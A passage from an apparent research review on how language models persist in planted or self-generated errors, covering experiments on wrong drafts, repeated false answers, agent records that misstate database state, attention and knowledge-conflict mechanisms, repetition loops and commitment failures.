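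Cheng and colleagues repeated the test, but told the model in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned it against copying it. Accuracy still fell well below the level without a draft on most tasks. The exception was the general-knowledge set, where ruling out one option makes the right one easier to find.

The researchers then looked only at responses in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The Nemotron models largely recovered, and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B did not recover, and on one of the mathematics sets it solved 34% of the problems after rejecting the draft, compared with 59% without a draft. The two figures cover different mixes of problems, but excluding the cases in which the model failed to recognise a wrong draft should have favoured it.

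A draft can influence a model's later attempts even after the model has rejected it. One example comes from Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Researchers represented each attempt as a tree and measured how similar two attempts were by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. After a wrong draft, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to that draft than attempts made from scratch were, even when the models had judged the draft to be wrong.

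Most of this evidence concerns the effect of reading errors, not of having made them. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so a model sometimes received its own work and often another's. The prompt did not say which model had written a draft. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote among independent answers improved steadily.

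The researchers weakened the effect by training GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. On one set of problems, this raised its score after a wrong draft from 18% to 41%, compared with 52% without a draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. This drawback is hard to avoid, because building on earlier text is useful whenever that text is right.

### The same wrong option

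In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model repeats one specific falsehood, which neither the running totals nor the drafts show. They wrote conversations in which a user asks a question, the assistant picks a wrong option, and the user asks the same question again without commenting on the answer. In three small open models, performance on six sets of questions fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after five.

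The models often repeated the planted error, which distraction alone would not explain. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, Nam and colleagues checked how many of the models' wrong answers matched the one they had planted. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would match it about a third of the time. In the seven models tested, the share was between 45% and 87% after two planted answers and between 75% and 99% after ten. The researchers had picked the planted option at random, so the models would have been unlikely to make many of these errors unprompted.

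The models also became more certain. The researchers asked each question 50 times and calculated the entropy of the chosen options, which is at most 2 bits. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 1.30 bits to 0.76 after two planted answers and 0.15 after ten. For Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.86 bits to zero. Correct planted answers had the same effect. The models had received no new evidence about the questions, so their confidence rose as the first view predicts.

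In these experiments, a model's initial accuracy on a question was a poor predictor of its accuracy after seeing the wrong answer. This doesn't fit the opening illustration, in which each assertion adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so strong knowledge should protect a model. If the model is nearly sure of the truth, one false assertion with k = 1.5 raises the probability of a false answer only from 2% to about 8%. The models may have been partly following a pattern in the conversation (same question, same reply) without weighing the answer as a claim about the world.

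Larger models showed the effect too. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial reasoning and programming, without multiple-choice options. They usually planted each model's most common mistake. After five such mistakes, performance fell by an average of 37% in spatial reasoning and 36% in programming. A model's most common mistake is closer to a natural error than a randomly chosen option is, although the model had not itself made the mistake five times in that conversation.

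The user's silence matters in this set-up. Someone who asks the same question five times without objecting gives no sign that the answer is wrong, and may even seem to want the same reply. In lock-in, by contrast, the user or a document contradicts the answer. The climate experiments described earlier suggest that an objection can change the outcome completely.

### Whose error it is

A wrong answer might cause more errors whoever wrote it, whereas the first view attributes them to the model's own text. Nam and colleagues tested this by moving the wrong answer from the assistant's earlier turns to the user's question, in the form "I think the correct answer is". In programming, one wrong suggestion from the user lowered performance by 45%, compared with 36% for five wrong answers from the assistant. In spatial reasoning, the figures were 39% and 37%.

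On matters of opinion, by contrast, the models were swayed more by their own earlier replies than by the user. The researchers asked them to say yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor employees. The models flipped from their usual answer 28% of the time when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, 18% when it came from the user, and less than 5% when it didn't appear at all. Models may be more likely to stay consistent with their earlier replies when there is no correct answer to check, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

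Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how a model treats its own earlier answers. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and let it answer again. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. In half of the trials the model could see its first answer. In the other half, "xx" replaced the answer, so the model had no record of its choice.

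Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it couldn't see its first choice and in 13.1% when it could. If we treat each rate as a single probability, the difference is about 1.2 in log-odds, not far below the 1.5 of the self-sustaining setting in the opening illustration. The correct value for a model's own guess is zero. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were new random draws, but k describes this contrast between drawing again when the earlier answer is hidden and repeating it when it is visible.

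Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer. If an independent adviser who is right 75% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 50%. But if seeing its own answer adds 1.2 to the log-odds it assigns to that answer, the adviser would have to be right about 91% of the time to bring its confidence down to 50%.

In practice the model's answer was not that hard to change, because the model also gave contrary advice more weight than the stated accuracy justified. When its first answer was visible, it never changed that answer after blank or supportive advice. If the three kinds of advice were equally common, it changed its answer in about 39% of trials with contrary advice. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the two biases together explain why models can seem both stubborn and easily swayed. A substantial k is therefore compatible with the frequent changes of answer that support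 the third view.

This experiment compares seeing an answer with not seeing it, so it does not show whether it matters who wrote the answer. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They placed a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own earlier reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated it verbatim as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. They then told the model to check the work and counted how often it explicitly rejected the wrong step.

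| Model (arithmetic problems) | Own reasoning only | Repeated by the user | Repeated in system memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 53% | 50% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% | 93% |

The models corrected an error much more readily when it seemed to come from someone else. Each figure is based on only 30 problems, and the differences for GPT-OSS-20B were not statistically significant. The conditions also differ in more than authorship, because a repeated claim is harder to overlook. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues marked the extra copy with brackets or tags that named no author. For the one model they tested this way, the marking accounted for part of the improvement and the author's role for the rest.

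The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, so a model that doesn't mention an error hasn't necessarily relied on it. This experiment therefore measures whether models admit an error more than whether it misleads them. That may also explain why the results seem to contradict those of Nam and colleagues, in which the user's mistakes were at least as harmful as the model's own. A model told to find faults readily finds them in what a user says, but a model that only has to solve a problem treats the user's suggestion as a hint. Estimating k from how often a model retracts a claim would probably give too high a value.

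### A picture that stays in view

In most of these experiments, nothing in the prompt contradicted the error, so the model could catch it only by working out the answer itself. An image can serve as contrary evidence because it remains available throughout a conversation. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,992 six-turn conversations about real photographs. The text gets one detail of each photograph wrong, for instance by calling a cheetah a leopard. The first two turns describe the photograph correctly, the third introduces the false detail, and the next two build on it. In the sixth turn, the user asks the model to look closely at the image again.

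Accuracy collapsed in the third to fifth turns and recovered in the sixth. The picture had not changed, so the models could have got the correct answer from it throughout, and a short instruction was enough to make them do so. This is a temporary form of lock-in, in which a false statement persists for several turns even though the evidence against it is still available.

It is less clear that the models' own text was responsible. The false detail came from the user's misleading questions as well as from earlier replies, and on the third view a model would accept it from the user anyway. The middle questions were also written to deceive, so they may have been harder than those at the start and end. Jiang and colleagues believe that the growing text drew the models away from the picture, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model had stopped using the picture or still used it but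 gave more weight to the text.

### When the record and the world disagree

When an agent acts on files and databases, an earlier error can remain there as well as in the conversation. If the agent has booked the wrong restaurant, the booking exists whether or not the conversation mentions it. Deleting the mistake from the conversation may remove a bad example, but it also removes the agent's only sign that something needs fixing. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the written record from the effect of the state of the world by changing each independently.

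One of their tests used a planning task in which an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid, such as a meal for each day of the week. The researchers froze 319 runs two-thirds of the way through the task, after an agent had entered a wrong value. They edited the record in different ways but left the wrong value in the grid, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured the share of the next few entries that ended up correct.

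With the original record, the models got 50% of these entries right. A note from the user that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, while a note of the same length with no information made no measurable difference. When the researchers instead rewrote the record so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value itself, the score fell to 44%, even though the text again contained the correct value.

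An agent may not go back to entries that its record marks as finished, but that would explain only part of the loss, because most of it fell on entries other than the one the record misreported. The note and the rewritten action differ in several ways, including who appears to have written them and whether the wrong value is still visible, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to authorship.

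The other test used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers stopped an agent just after it changed a database, for example by sending an email. They then made the record report either success or failure, and set the database to its state either before or after the change. The table shows how often the two models completed the whole task.

| What the record reports | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
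|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

A report of success helped when it was true and did harm when it was false. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test with six more models and found a clear effect in the same direction in six of the eight. False reports of failure also did harm. In tasks where the change had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs when the first attempt was wrongly recorded as a failure, compared with 4% when it was correctly recorded as a success.

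GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 responded to the state of the database as well as to their records. When the record reported success, they repeated the request in 53% of runs if the change was missing from the database and in 10% if it was present. This still resembles lock-in, because a false entry in the record continues to influence the agent's actions. But the agent would have had to query the database to find the contrary evidence, which was not in the preceding text. Most of the models were also continuing a history that another model had begun. The exception was GPT-5.5 in AppWorld, which continued its own history and depended on the record more than Claude did, though it was also already better at the tasks.

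The mismatch that the researchers created also occurs without intervention. In the runs that supplied their planning examples, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of these, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's own record confirmed as entered.

### Planted errors and inherited ones

Nearly all of these experiments plant the error, because a model's errors would cluster on hard questions even if none caused another. Suppose a model's own text has no effect on its later answers, and it answers falsely 10% of the time on easy questions and 90% of the time on hard ones. If half the questions are hard, it is wrong half the time overall. But when its first answer is false, the question is probably hard, and a second answer to the same question will be false 82% of the time. Someone who only watched conversations would wrongly conclude that errors cause errors. When experimenters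 plant a false answer on every question, the second answer will be false 50% of the time, which matches the overall rate.

A drawback of planting an error is that it may not behave like one the model has learned. A randomly chosen option has little support in the model's prior, whereas the claim that the year was 2024 presumably had a lot in Gemini 3's. An earlier statement might have more influence if it fits the prior. But if the prior is already strong, the statement can't raise the probability much. With k = 1.5, the probability of a false answer would rise only from 88% to 97%, so self-stabilisation would occur, but the model would probably have given the false answer anyway.

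The evidence that k is above zero is strong for planted errors. Models repeat a wrong option they had no reason to choose and become more certain of it, and both effects grow as the option appears more often. The value of k varies a great deal between models and tasks, and it can fall to about zero when a model reasons afresh and doesn't need to consult its earlier answers. The comparisons with users' mistakes suggest that much of the effect comes from a claim being in the text, whoever made it. This conclusion is weaker than the first view requires.

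There is much less evidence on whether errors persist when something contradicts them. Several experiments did include evidence against the error in the prompt, such as the flight lists, the warning that a draft was wrong, the advice about latitudes, the photographs and the note that corrected an agent's entry. The latitude experiment measured the effect of a model's own answer most directly. There, the model still changed its answer in roughly two cases out of five when given contrary advice, and most of the original answers were correct. None of these studies took a false belief that a model had learned in training, had the model state it, and then compared the model's response to a genuine document with and without that statement in its context.

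## Is the supplied evidence ignored, or read and overruled?

When a model keeps a false answer despite a document that contradicts it, the document may have had little effect, or it may have had its full effect but been outweighed. In the opening illustration, either e is small, or e is intact but a + kn is larger. Bhatt's description of a model that must suppress the context to assert a falsehood fits both cases. The user sees the same answer either way, so researchers have examined models' internals and compared their outputs with and without the evidence.

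### How a document can lose inside a model

Modern chatbots run on transformers, networks that represent each token as a long list of numbers and refine the list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. For example, a head at the end of "The year is" may copy information from a date in a document. The layers also contain feed-forward networks, which work on one position at a time and hold much of what the model learned in training. Both kinds of component add their output to the list, and the model turns the final version into probabilities for the next token.

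A head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the tokens so far. It scores every token and gives the evidence a share of

w = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s is the score of the evidence and the sum runs over all other tokens. Suppose that one token of evidence scores 5 and 100 irrelevant tokens score 0. The evidence then gets 60% of the attention. Another 100 irrelevant tokens would cut this to 43%, but a single rival that also scores 5 would cut it to 37%.

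A document that gives the year as 2025 could therefore fail to correct the model in several ways. The heads may attend mostly to other text, including the model's own "2024". They may pick up the date, but the later layers may not use it. Or the document may have its full effect, but the feed-forward layers may add enough support for 2024 to outweigh it.

### Competition for attention

Attention tends to shift away from the evidence when other statements compete with it. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) gave five small open models a text containing a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code at the end. With neutral filler such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even in texts of 32,000 tokens. When the filler was sentences in the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, the model's accuracy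 fell to 11–21%.

The rival codes caused most of the drop in the correct code's probability. In texts of 2,048 tokens, one rival lowered the correct code's log-probability by 1.37 on average, which cut its probability to about a quarter of the original. Two rivals lowered the log-probability by 2.24, and six or more by 3.45. The first rival had the largest effect, as the first example does in the equation of Bigelow and colleagues. Across the five models, the attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in these losses, while the length of the text explained at most 8%.

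A false statement in a model's own text would be a rival of this kind, so the result is a reason to expect a positive k. But Liu's rivals were supplied to the model, which did not write them. Nothing marked one code as more trustworthy than another, so a model that picked among them at random was not ignoring evidence. Liu also measured attention without altering it, so the experiment does not show that the loss of attention caused the errors.

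### Attention is not influence

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured the balance between the supplied context and the model's own text directly. For each head, at each step of the answer, they calculated

R = A_context / (A_context + A_own)

where A_context is the average attention per token of the context and A_own is the average per token of the answer so far.

If a head spreads its attention evenly over a 900-token document and the answer, the document gets 90% of the total attention after 100 tokens of answer and 50% after 900. A fall in the document's total share can therefore result from a longer answer alone. R stays at 50% throughout because it uses averages.

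Chuang and colleagues trained a classifier on the ratios from every head in Llama-2-7B-Chat to detect passages that the source did not support. After training on question answering, it scored 0.85 on summaries, where guessing would score 0.5. They then had the model write eight candidate continuations at a time and kept the one the classifier rated highest. The share of accurate summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%.

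The ratios contain information about errors, but a low ratio isn't always a bad sign. *LEMON* (2026) summarises the finding as a higher risk of error when the model attends mainly to its earlier answer. In some heads, however, more attention to the model's own text was associated with accurate statements. A classifier that used only 100 of these heads scored 0.74, and one that used 100 heads with the opposite pattern scored 0.75. Chuang and colleagues suspect that heads in the first group keep an answer consistent, which is equally necessary whether the answer is true or false.

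More basically, a token can receive a lot of attention and still have little influence on the output. An attention head multiplies the information it extracts from a token by its attention to that token. That information may be trivial, and other components may cancel the head's contribution. Models routinely put a lot of attention on the first tokens of their input, which often contain little information about the answer.

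### Found but not used

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that models find a fact and then fail to use it. The paper studies answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote from accurate documents, using human annotations of the errors in those answers. It explains the errors in terms of copying heads, which carry information from one token to another, and certain late feed-forward layers that add stored knowledge.

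Sun and colleagues measured how closely the model's internal representation of each answer word resembled those of the parts of the document that an attention head attended to. They also measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's provisional prediction. In answers with errors, the resemblance was lower for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and the late feed-forward layers made larger changes.

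A low resemblance could mean that the heads had attended to the wrong passage. To check, the researchers took the passage that received the most attention while the model was writing an error and asked GPT-4o whether it contained information that exposed the error. It did in 77.5% of cases, so most of this model's errors arose after attention had reached the right part of the document. The figure comes from a single older model and relies on GPT-4o's judgement. Many of the errors also involved no conflict with a false prior, because they were additions that the document merely failed to support.

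Interventions gave the account some support. When Sun and colleagues scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads, or multiplied the output of five knowledge-bearing layers by ten, correct answers became less probable than after the same changes to neighbouring components. But a tenfold increase is drastic, and making correct answers less probable does not show how errors arise naturally. A more relevant test strengthened the copying heads and weakened the knowledge layers whenever an error seemed likely. This made answers somewhat more truthful, again according to GPT-4o.

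(Jeripity Venkata cites this account to explain why irrelevant text can make a model lose its own knowledge, but it describes the reverse, in which stored knowledge displaces the text.)

*MWE-ECL*, a 2026 study, makes a similar distinction by testing behaviour. It tests whether a model can still retrieve a distant piece of context, and separately whether that context changes a response for which the model already has a competing default. According to its title, recoverable context "Does Not Always Override Local Lexical Priors", so a model that can quote a document on request may still answer as if the document were absent.

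### Memory heads and context heads

If stored knowledge and the document compete, a few components might determine which one the model follows. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, searched for these components using the false statements about capitals that Fouilhé and colleagues later tested on newer models. For each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B, they calculated whether its output favoured the memorised capital or the one in the prompt. They called the first type memory heads and the second in-context heads.

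When the researchers multiplied one memory head's contribution by −0.7, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect, so this is a stronger intervention than switching it off. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%.

This head promoted geographical words and was not a general switch between memory and evidence. When Yu and colleagues applied the same adjustment to a broader set of facts, both memorised answers and answers from the prompt became rarer. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) had more success by removing several conflicting heads, and reported increases of 44.0% in the use of memory and 38.5% in the use of context.

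But the role of a head can change with the wording of the evidence. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma-2B either a bare false sentence about a capital or a coherent false paragraph, and switched off its heads one at a time. They selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after the bare sentence. Removing two of these four lowered that probability after the paragraph. Removing one of the two raised it by 13 percentage points after the sentence and lowered it by 17 after the paragraph.

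The effects of separate interventions did not add up either. After a coherent paragraph, the memorised answer had a probability of 3%. Intervening on the most effective component raised this to 12%, and on the top three to 24%, but on the top ten only to 14%. Li and colleagues conclude that what a component does depends on what the earlier layers pass to it. This counts against any account in which lock-in is a single switch from "context" to "memory". The experiments did not test whether a model's own text could reverse a head's role, as a paragraph in the prompt did.

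Li and colleagues designed a method to address this problem. They selected attention heads that had a consistent effect across several kinds of conflict, recorded the heads' outputs in an ordinary run, and added scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. This recovered the memorised answer in most cases, even when a coherent paragraph contradicted it. The paragraph had therefore outweighed the memorised answer without erasing it from the model.

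Fouilhé and colleagues converted the internal state after each layer into a provisional prediction. Memorised answers and answers from the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, which suggests that the conflict is resolved there. All the layers run before the model writes each token, so stored knowledge can overrule a document before the first word of the answer, as the second view holds.

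### The same answer with and without the evidence

A simpler approach is to give the model the same question and the same partial answer twice, once with the document and once without it, and compare the probabilities. For a possible next token y at position t, the effect of the document is

D(y) = log P(y | document, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P(y | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ is the answer so far. If D is zero for every token, the document has had no effect. If D is large for the correct answer and the false one still wins, the model has used the document and overruled it.

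Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, turned this comparison into a method called context-aware decoding. In their example, LLaMA reads that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but says that it has won two. Their method replaces the usual probabilities with

softmax[(1 + α) z_with − α z_without]

Here z_with and z_without are the model's raw scores for each token with and without the document, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The setting α controls the size of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

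The opening illustration shows what the adjustment does. With the document, the log-odds of the false answer are a − e + kn, and without it they are a + kn. The method combines them as

(1 + α)(a − e + kn) − α(a + kn) = a − (1 + α)e + kn

It therefore multiplies the weight of the evidence by 1 + α and leaves the weights of the prior and the model's own text unchanged. In the self-sustaining setting, after two false assertions, α = 1 would lower the probability of the false answer from 88% to 27%. If the document had no effect to begin with, the multiplication would change nothing.

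On passages with substituted answers, like those of Longpre's team, setting α = 1 raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. For many of the answers that changed, the passage must already have influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer. FLAN-T5 11B, which had instruction training, already matched the passage 73.0% of the time and rose only to 77.1%. Its accuracy on the original, unaltered questions fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) refine the method, the first aiming to avoid harm when there is nothing to correct.

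D measures how much the document affects the next words given what the model has already written. It doesn't measure how much the model's own text affects them, because that text appears in both terms, and this limits its use as a measure of lock-in. D also depends on where it is measured. Once a model has written "Argentina has won two", the next words will probably be "World Cups" with or without the document, so D is close to zero there even if the document strongly affected the number.

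### Loops of words

The clearest known case of text sustaining itself is the repetition loop, in which a model writes the same passage over and over. For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues collected 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long square roots, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, Qwen3-32B on 31%, and Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning on 5%. Every kind of model produced loops of digits, but loops of whole statements were common in many open reasoning models and rare in base models and ordinary assistants.

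A loop of statements typically begins when a model can't find a solution but keeps generating. It writes more and more sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait", rephrases the same ideas, and finally repeats itself verbatim. Token entropy then drops almost to zero. These models' attention heads normally concentrate on the start of the input and the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens repeat, they receive even more attention, which makes further repetition more likely.

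Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, explain why each round resembles the last. In many models, attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are, not on their absolute positions, so a passage that repeats at regular intervals produces nearly the same pattern of scores each time. The software also caches its calculations for earlier tokens, which keeps the repeated passages available to the heads.

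Their remedy is to detect the loop, delete the repeated stretch from the cache, and keep the opening of the input with a sample of other tokens. This cut the share of runs that ended in loops by more than 90 percentage points. It resembles the opening illustration's test of deleting a model's earlier answers and asking again. The deletion also removes much of the other context, so the improvement may not come only from removing the repetition. Still, this is an intervention, whereas Duan and colleagues mainly observed attention.

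Repeating a sentence in a loop is different from sustaining a false belief. The sentence may be true, or it may make no claim at all, like "Wait, let me check that again". Gemini 3, by contrast, held to one claim with Karpathy while producing new arguments for it. Loops of statements often start when a model can't settle on an answer, whereas lock-in starts with a confident answer. The loop experiments also did not supply evidence against the repeated text.

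The stage in which ideas repeat before words do is closer to lock-in. However, Duan and colleagues identified it by grouping sentences for which the model's internal states were similar, so two sentences on the same subject could fall into one group even if they contradicted each other.

### Does evidence fade as an answer grows?

A long answer puts more text between the evidence and the next word, so the evidence might lose influence through distance alone. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that added length does harm even when a model can retrieve everything it needs. According to Liu, its main evidence is that performance fell by at least 7.9% when the researchers added 30,000 tokens but hid them from the model's attention. Liu found that hiding filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the code task by 46 percentage points, while the same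 filler did no harm when it was visible. Hiding tokens leaves a gap in the position numbering, which models don't encounter in training. Length can still matter in other tasks. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

An answer usually discusses the same subject as the evidence, unlike blank space or random words. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used more relevant text. They added flawed or misleading snippets to TruthfulQA questions over 15 rounds and tracked attention in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They report an "attention-locking" threshold beyond which errors become resistant to correction, which sounds very much like lock-in.

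The evidence for this threshold is weak. GPT-4o wrote the added text, so the models were not given their own errors, and the procedure adds text in every round without a separate attempt at correction. The threshold is about 0.69 on a measure of how far attention has moved from its original pattern. With natural logarithms, the measure's maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693. Adding text raises the measure towards that maximum because attention moves to tokens that were not there at the start. The threshold may therefore reflect the measure's upper limit rather than a change in the model.

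From the seventh round on, three different models had the same scores for how closely their answers matched the reference, 0.8228 with one kind of added text and 0.8119 with the other. Independent answers would hardly agree to four decimal places, so the scores may have reflected the added text that the models shared.

Pictures could provide a clearer test, because the evidence stays the same while the description grows. In the *MM-Snowball* conversations, asking the model to look again restored accuracy, which suggests that it hadn't permanently lost access to the picture. But the questions changed from turn to turn, so the experiment doesn't measure how a picture's influence changes within one long description. A direct test would compare the model's output probabilities with and without the picture at each point in the description.

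None of these studies shows a document losing influence over a learned falsehood as the model writes more. Sun and colleagues averaged their measures over whole answers, Shi and colleagues scored short answers in their tests of knowledge conflicts, and Liu's codes were invented, so the models had no prior about them. In the closest behavioural result, from Jeripity Venkata, most models followed a contradicting sentence less often after giving their own answer. The answer may have reduced e, the weight of the new sentence, or added to kn while e stayed the same.

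## Does certainty about wording separate from certainty about fact?

A model that has just dated a study to 2019 may be almost certain of its next words but highly uncertain about when the study appeared. Phan's version of the first view predicts that this gap between certainty about wording and certainty about fact appears in invented answers, and that post-training widens it. No experiment has tested the whole prediction, but researchers have measured how fast a model's options narrow as it writes and how probable the true answer was when a model began a false one.

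### How fast the options narrow

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure narrowing with the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has at each token. For an answer of N tokens with total entropy H (in natural logarithms), it is

B = exp(H / N)

The formula treats each token as a choice among B equally likely options, where B is the branching factor, so there are Bᴺ possible texts of N tokens. A branching factor of 12 allows about 62 billion texts of ten tokens, while a factor of 1.2 allows about six. In the earlier example of four equally likely dates, suppose the answer has ten tokens and only the year is uncertain. Then H is ln 4 and B is about 1.15. Because B is an average over all ten tokens, it doesn't show that nine were certain and one was a four-way guess.

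Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each prompt and calculated B for every five tokens. B usually fell as the answer got longer, in both base and post-trained models. It fell even when the prompt was random tokens and so contained no factual question.

They then replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor rose at once, then fell again as the model added its own text. The pattern appeared in three pairs of base and post-trained models, although Qwen3-4B-Instruct's branching factor started so low that noise made its curve hard to read. Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), includes the same experiment.

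Yang and colleagues conclude that models narrow their own options by reading what they have written, but their experiment doesn't show that authorship matters. Although they treat the source of the opening as the only change, the experiment also replaced the model's coherent text with gibberish, after which almost anything might follow. A fluent opening by another writer might have narrowed the options just as much.

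Information theory also predicts some narrowing in any text. On average, more context can't make the next token harder to predict:

H(Y₁₁ | Y₁ … Y₁₀) ≤ H(Y₁₁ | Y₂ … Y₁₀)

If a text has the same statistical properties throughout, the right-hand side equals H(Y₁₀ | Y₁ … Y₉), the uncertainty one token earlier, so uncertainty per token can only fall or stay level. Models' output doesn't meet this condition exactly, so B can rise in places, but the tendency doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

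Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, derive a formula for the narrowing that follows the first token of an answer. Let p be the probability of the answer before the model begins it, and γ the chance that the model opens that answer with one of its usual first tokens. Let K be the number of candidate answers, and ε the highest chance that a rival answer opens with one of the same tokens. Once the model has written such a token, the probability of the answer is at least

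γp / (γp + (K − 1)ε)

With p = 30%, γ = 0.9, ten candidates and ε = 0.001, one token raises the probability from 30% to at least 97%. The formula has no term for truth, so a correct answer produces the same jump as a false one.

A model with a branching factor close to 1 may still be able to retract a claim. Before calculating B, Yang and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens, enough to cover 90% of the probability, so their measure could count a 5% chance of starting a retraction as zero.

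Unexpected news can widen the options again. In another test, they gave models a task, a half-finished plan, and a report of what happened next. In one scenario, a robot was carrying a package down a warehouse corridor, and the report described either steady progress or a cart blocking the way. The branching factor for the next step was higher after bad news than after good news, but random noise also raised it, and the rise was smaller in heavily post-trained models. A small rise could mean that a model ignored the news, or that it immediately settled on a good new plan.

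### Narrow wording and varying answers

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs that a model becomes fixed on one line of reasoning. They took answers from a reasoning version of Llama-8B, cut them off after 25 or 200 tokens, and had the model write new endings. Accuracy fell in both cases, and fell more with the 200-token cutoff. They interpret this as the model "locking into trajectories".

The drop is puzzling. If a model writes both the beginning and the new ending under the same settings, the complete text has the same distribution as an ordinary answer, so average accuracy shouldn't change. A similar test in Yang's dissertation suggests an explanation. Its score came from a majority vote among several endings. Endings that share a beginning also share its mistakes, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors than a vote among independent answers. If the first test also used a vote,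 its scores suggest that much of an answer, right or wrong, is settled by the 200th token.

The branching factor is a poor guide to how much a model's answers vary. On a set of science questions, the 8B and 70B versions of the reasoning model both had a branching factor of 1.23. But when Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew single answers, the standard deviation of the scores was 27.1 points for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger. Among models of the same size, however, lower branching factors went with steadier scores.

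They give two invented cases in which uncertainty about wording differs from uncertainty about meaning. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two synonyms that lead to the same sentence, its branching factor at that token is 2, although the meaning is settled. If it has a 99% chance of choosing one word and a 1% chance of choosing another that leads to a quite different meaning, the factor is only about 1.06.

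### A false answer with the true one available

A model can begin the same answer in several ways. To measure how much support an answer has at its first token, Yeom and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it:

P_mass(c) = Σ P(v | question)

where the sum runs over every token v that can begin answer c. In their example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24%, "St" 12% and "C" 13%, and all the openings together came to 50%. "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", had 31%. The software always took the most probable token, so the model wrote "Mos" although the right answer had more support in total.

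In the study, a false answer counts as a commitment failure if the possible openings of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 20%. Nine post-trained models were each asked 3,000 short factual questions, and the table shows results for six of them. The last column counts only the failures in which the model's first token could not have begun the right answer.

| Post-trained model | False answers | Commitment failures, as a share of false answers | Those with a wrong first token |
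|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |

Commitment failures made up a larger share of errors in larger models. Their number also rose, from 401 in the smallest Llama model to 780 in the largest, so the increase in share was not due only to a drop in other errors.

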